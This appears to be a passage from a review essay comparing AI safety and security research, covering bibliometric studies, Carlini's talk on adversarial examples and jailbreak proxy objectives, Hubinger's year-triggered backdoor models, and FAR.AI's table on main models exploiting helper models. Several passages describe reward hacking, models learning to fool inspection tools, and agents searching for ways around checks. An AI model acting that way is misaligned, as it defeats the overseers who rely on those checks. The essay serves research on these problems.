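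*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews 383 mostly peer-reviewed safety papers gathered by November 2023. Attacks and defences formed one of the four groups of terms in the papers' titles and abstracts, which is unsurprising because "robust" was one of the search terms. Even so, more of the papers dealt with random noise and outliers than with attackers.

Which papers count as safety research depends heavily on how safety is defined. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) uses a broad definition that includes robustness. Silva and Oduro's collection contained 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety. Silva and Oduro labelled only 27.3% of these as safety, with 31.0% under reliability and 32.1% under general machine learning. Claims that safety research is growing, or turning towards attacks,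 are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how robustness was classified.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller also studied collaboration, but between safety and ethics researchers. They took 6,442 papers from 12 conferences and linked authors who had written together. Of these links, 83.1% joined two safety researchers or two ethics researchers.

This figure probably overstates the separation, because the calculation apparently leaves out authors who had published on both subjects, who made up 51% of the authors in the network. The share was 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers, which implies 2.77 links within safety and 2.14 within ethics for every link between the two groups. The overall share is then 4.92 out of 5.92, or 83.1%, which matches the published figure.

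Roytburg and Miller also found that 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were connected by a chain of five or fewer co-authorships, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random to allow for chance. The gap is real but much smaller than the 83.1% figure suggests.

None of these studies measures how often safety and security researchers cite each other or write papers together. The same method would work for that question, but the sample would need to include the main security conferences. Roytburg and Miller's sample includes only one conference on machine learning security, SaTML.

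### Carlini's warning to alignment researchers

Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher known for breaking other people's defences, gave alignment researchers a talk called *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* (Carlini, 2024). He said that his field had written over 9,000 papers in ten years on small changes to images and had made very limited progress.

Image defences should be easy to check, because anyone who can train a classifier can attack it with the same kind of calculation. But researchers keep getting the check wrong. Carlini showed this with a defence published that year at a top security conference. The classifier had 92% accuracy on ordinary photos, and the attack supplied with the defence raised its accuracy to 100% on a subset of them. An attack that raises accuracy must be changing the images in the wrong direction, so Carlini reversed it by changing one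 character in the code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

Carlini thinks that alignment researchers have a harder problem, because nobody can write a mathematical function that equals 1 exactly when a chatbot's answer explains how to build a bomb. Attackers use a substitute, such as the probability that the answer begins with "Sure, here is how to build a bomb". If an attack on the substitute fails, some other wording may still work. Text also consists of separate tokens, so an attacker cannot change it by tiny amounts as he can a pixel. When asked whether text might be easier to defend because there are fewer possible inputs, Carlini agreed that it might. But he could find out within two days whether an image defence worked, and he doubted that anyone could do the same for a language model.

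He advised choosing a problem that does not contain the adversarial example problem, but he did not suggest a particular one.

### Does an adversary bound the worst case?

Carlini also explained why people who don't expect any attacker should care about attacks. If an adversary cannot make a model deceive its user even by trying, the model will not do so by chance. Let $f(x)$ be 1 if input $x$ makes the model fail and 0 otherwise. For any source $D$ that only produces inputs from a set $S$,

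$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[f(x)=1\big] \;\le\; \max_{x\in S} f(x)$$

If no input in $S$ makes the model fail, the right-hand side is zero, and so is the chance of an accident.

The inequality is true, but applying it to a real test requires two assumptions. The first is that the adversary searched well enough to find a failure if one exists, which is doubtful given Carlini's record of breaking defences. The second is that the inputs that arrive by chance belong to the set the adversary searched.

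Hidden triggers are a good test of the argument. Hubinger and colleagues trained models with a backdoor that a particular year sets off. Testers who never thought to enter that year would find nothing, but the backdoor would still go off when the year arrived, without any attacker. A failed attack is therefore useful evidence against accidents the attacker could imitate, but much weaker evidence about conditions nobody thought to try.

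### Helper models that can be fooled

Researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, drew a different lesson from the same weaknesses. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), they point out that most plans for aligning a powerful model rely on a helper model to train it or check it. If the helper has exploitable mistakes, the main model may learn to exploit them. They rated five plans by their own judgement:

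| Plan | Main model's ability to exploit the helper | Its incentive | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A learned model scores the main model's answers during training | Medium | High | High |
| Helpers assist people in judging work that is too hard for them to check | Medium | High | High |
| The main model imitates human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| An imitating model consults copies of itself, and training condenses the result into a new model | High | Low | Medium |
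| A tool inspects the main model but doesn't train it | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The incentive matters because training a model against a scoring network can act as an attack on that network, as it does in reward hacking. A model trained on human examples only has to match them. An inspection tool gives no reward, but developers who keep adjusting a model until it passes will gradually train it to fool the tool.

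In March 2023, the researchers also gave their personal estimates of when developers would make AI systems robust enough that nobody could exploit them to cause a catastrophe. They gave a 20% chance that this would happen before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that it would happen afterwards, and a 35% chance that it never would. They doubted that robustness would arrive as models became more capable, as many people in AI safety had expected, partly because FAR.AI's own attack had beaten KataGo. They allowed, however, that truly intelligent systems might still be robust.

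They favoured building methods that still work when some of the models can be fooled, because other researchers had already worked hard on robustness with modest results. Like Carlini's advice, this means alignment does not have to wait for a solution to adversarial examples.

### The case for images, and against them

Salvatore and colleagues took the opposite view when they called adversarial examples a warm-up problem for alignment. The case for starting with images is that people can recognise a cat without being able to write down how they do it, just as they can't write down all their values. Developers convey both through examples, and the resulting model agrees with people nearly all the time. The remaining disagreements can be both extremely rare and extremely numerous. If each of the 3,072 values in a photo may stay the same or move one step up or down, more than $10^{1465}$ pictures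 are possible. If only one in $10^{100}$ of them fools the network, random testing will never find one, yet more than $10^{1365}$ exist.

On this view, training against one failure at a time cannot remove them all, and images are an easy place to look for a better method because researchers already agree on labels and tests. A 2024 defence that followed this reasoning borrowed ideas from biological vision and needed no adversarial training. It seemed to match or beat the most robust networks with a small fraction of the computation. Other researchers later contested its robustness, so it is still unclear whether the approach works.

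The opposing view is that worst-case robustness to small image changes matters little for alignment. The strongest argument for it is that alignment researchers fear a capable system that pursues the wrong goal or meets a situation nobody foresaw, and neither involves an attacker who shifts pixels by one per cent. A classifier that resists every such shift can still fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Real attackers don't have to keep their changes small, since they can rotate a picture or put a sticker on an object. Carlini himself said of his cat image that a network classifies as guacamole, "This is not a real threat." Even a system that people can fool need not be dangerous, and FAR.AI's researchers concede this for a main model that is otherwise aligned.

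Work on images also takes time from other problems. Toner and Acharya suggest that the prestige of adversarial examples may have led researchers to neglect related questions. A defence can still be useful after attackers have bypassed it. Qi and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Hendrycks and Dietterich in which one such defence made classifiers substantially more robust to ordinary image corruptions.

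This is a good argument against treating pixel changes as an alignment problem in their own right. It is less convincing about worst cases in general, because it assumes that nothing in the system is searching for mistakes. A chatbot trained on a flawed scorer does in effect search for them, as did the agents that spent days looking for ways around OpenAI's checks. During such a search, an average error rate is a poor guide to what will happen. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how often future systems will involve this kind of search, which experiments on images cannot determine.

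### Differences in everyday research

The differences between the two fields show up in ordinary choices about what to assume, what to test and where to publish:

| | Security research | Safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | A person who studies the system and adapts | Accidents, unfamiliar conditions and badly chosen objectives, and increasingly misuse too |
| Standard of proof | One working attack is enough to show a weakness, and a defence must survive attacks designed against it | A measured failure rate can be enough for accidents, though red-teaming uses the security standard |
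| Objects studied | Attacks on models, theft of models, and leaks of private training data | The inner workings of models, training them to behave as intended, and ways of supervising them |
| Main venues | Security conferences and AI conferences | AI conferences, company reports and online forums |

The two standards of proof suit different kinds of failure. Accidents tend to happen at a fairly steady rate, so developers can estimate it from enough data. As Qi and colleagues explain, past data are a much poorer guide to attacks, because attackers keep changing their methods.

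The two communities' lists of research objects overlap most for language models. Zhang includes a review of defences against jailbreaks in the security sample, and Silva and Oduro count attacks on language models as safety, so the same jailbreak paper could be counted as both. Privacy research is split across even more categories. Silva and Oduro put methods for training on private data under ethics and attacks that extract such data from a language model under safety, while security researchers study both.

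The communities probably meet most often at AI conferences. Security and privacy researchers wrote the reviews that cite the 1,162 papers in Zhang's sample, yet 629 of those papers appeared at AI venues and only 279 at security venues. In 2021 ICLR, an AI conference, hosted a workshop on security and safety in machine learning, whose organisers noted the two communities' different perspectives and called for them to work together. Safety researchers also discuss much of their work on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh left these forums out of their review, and a security researcher who reads only conference papers would miss those discussions.
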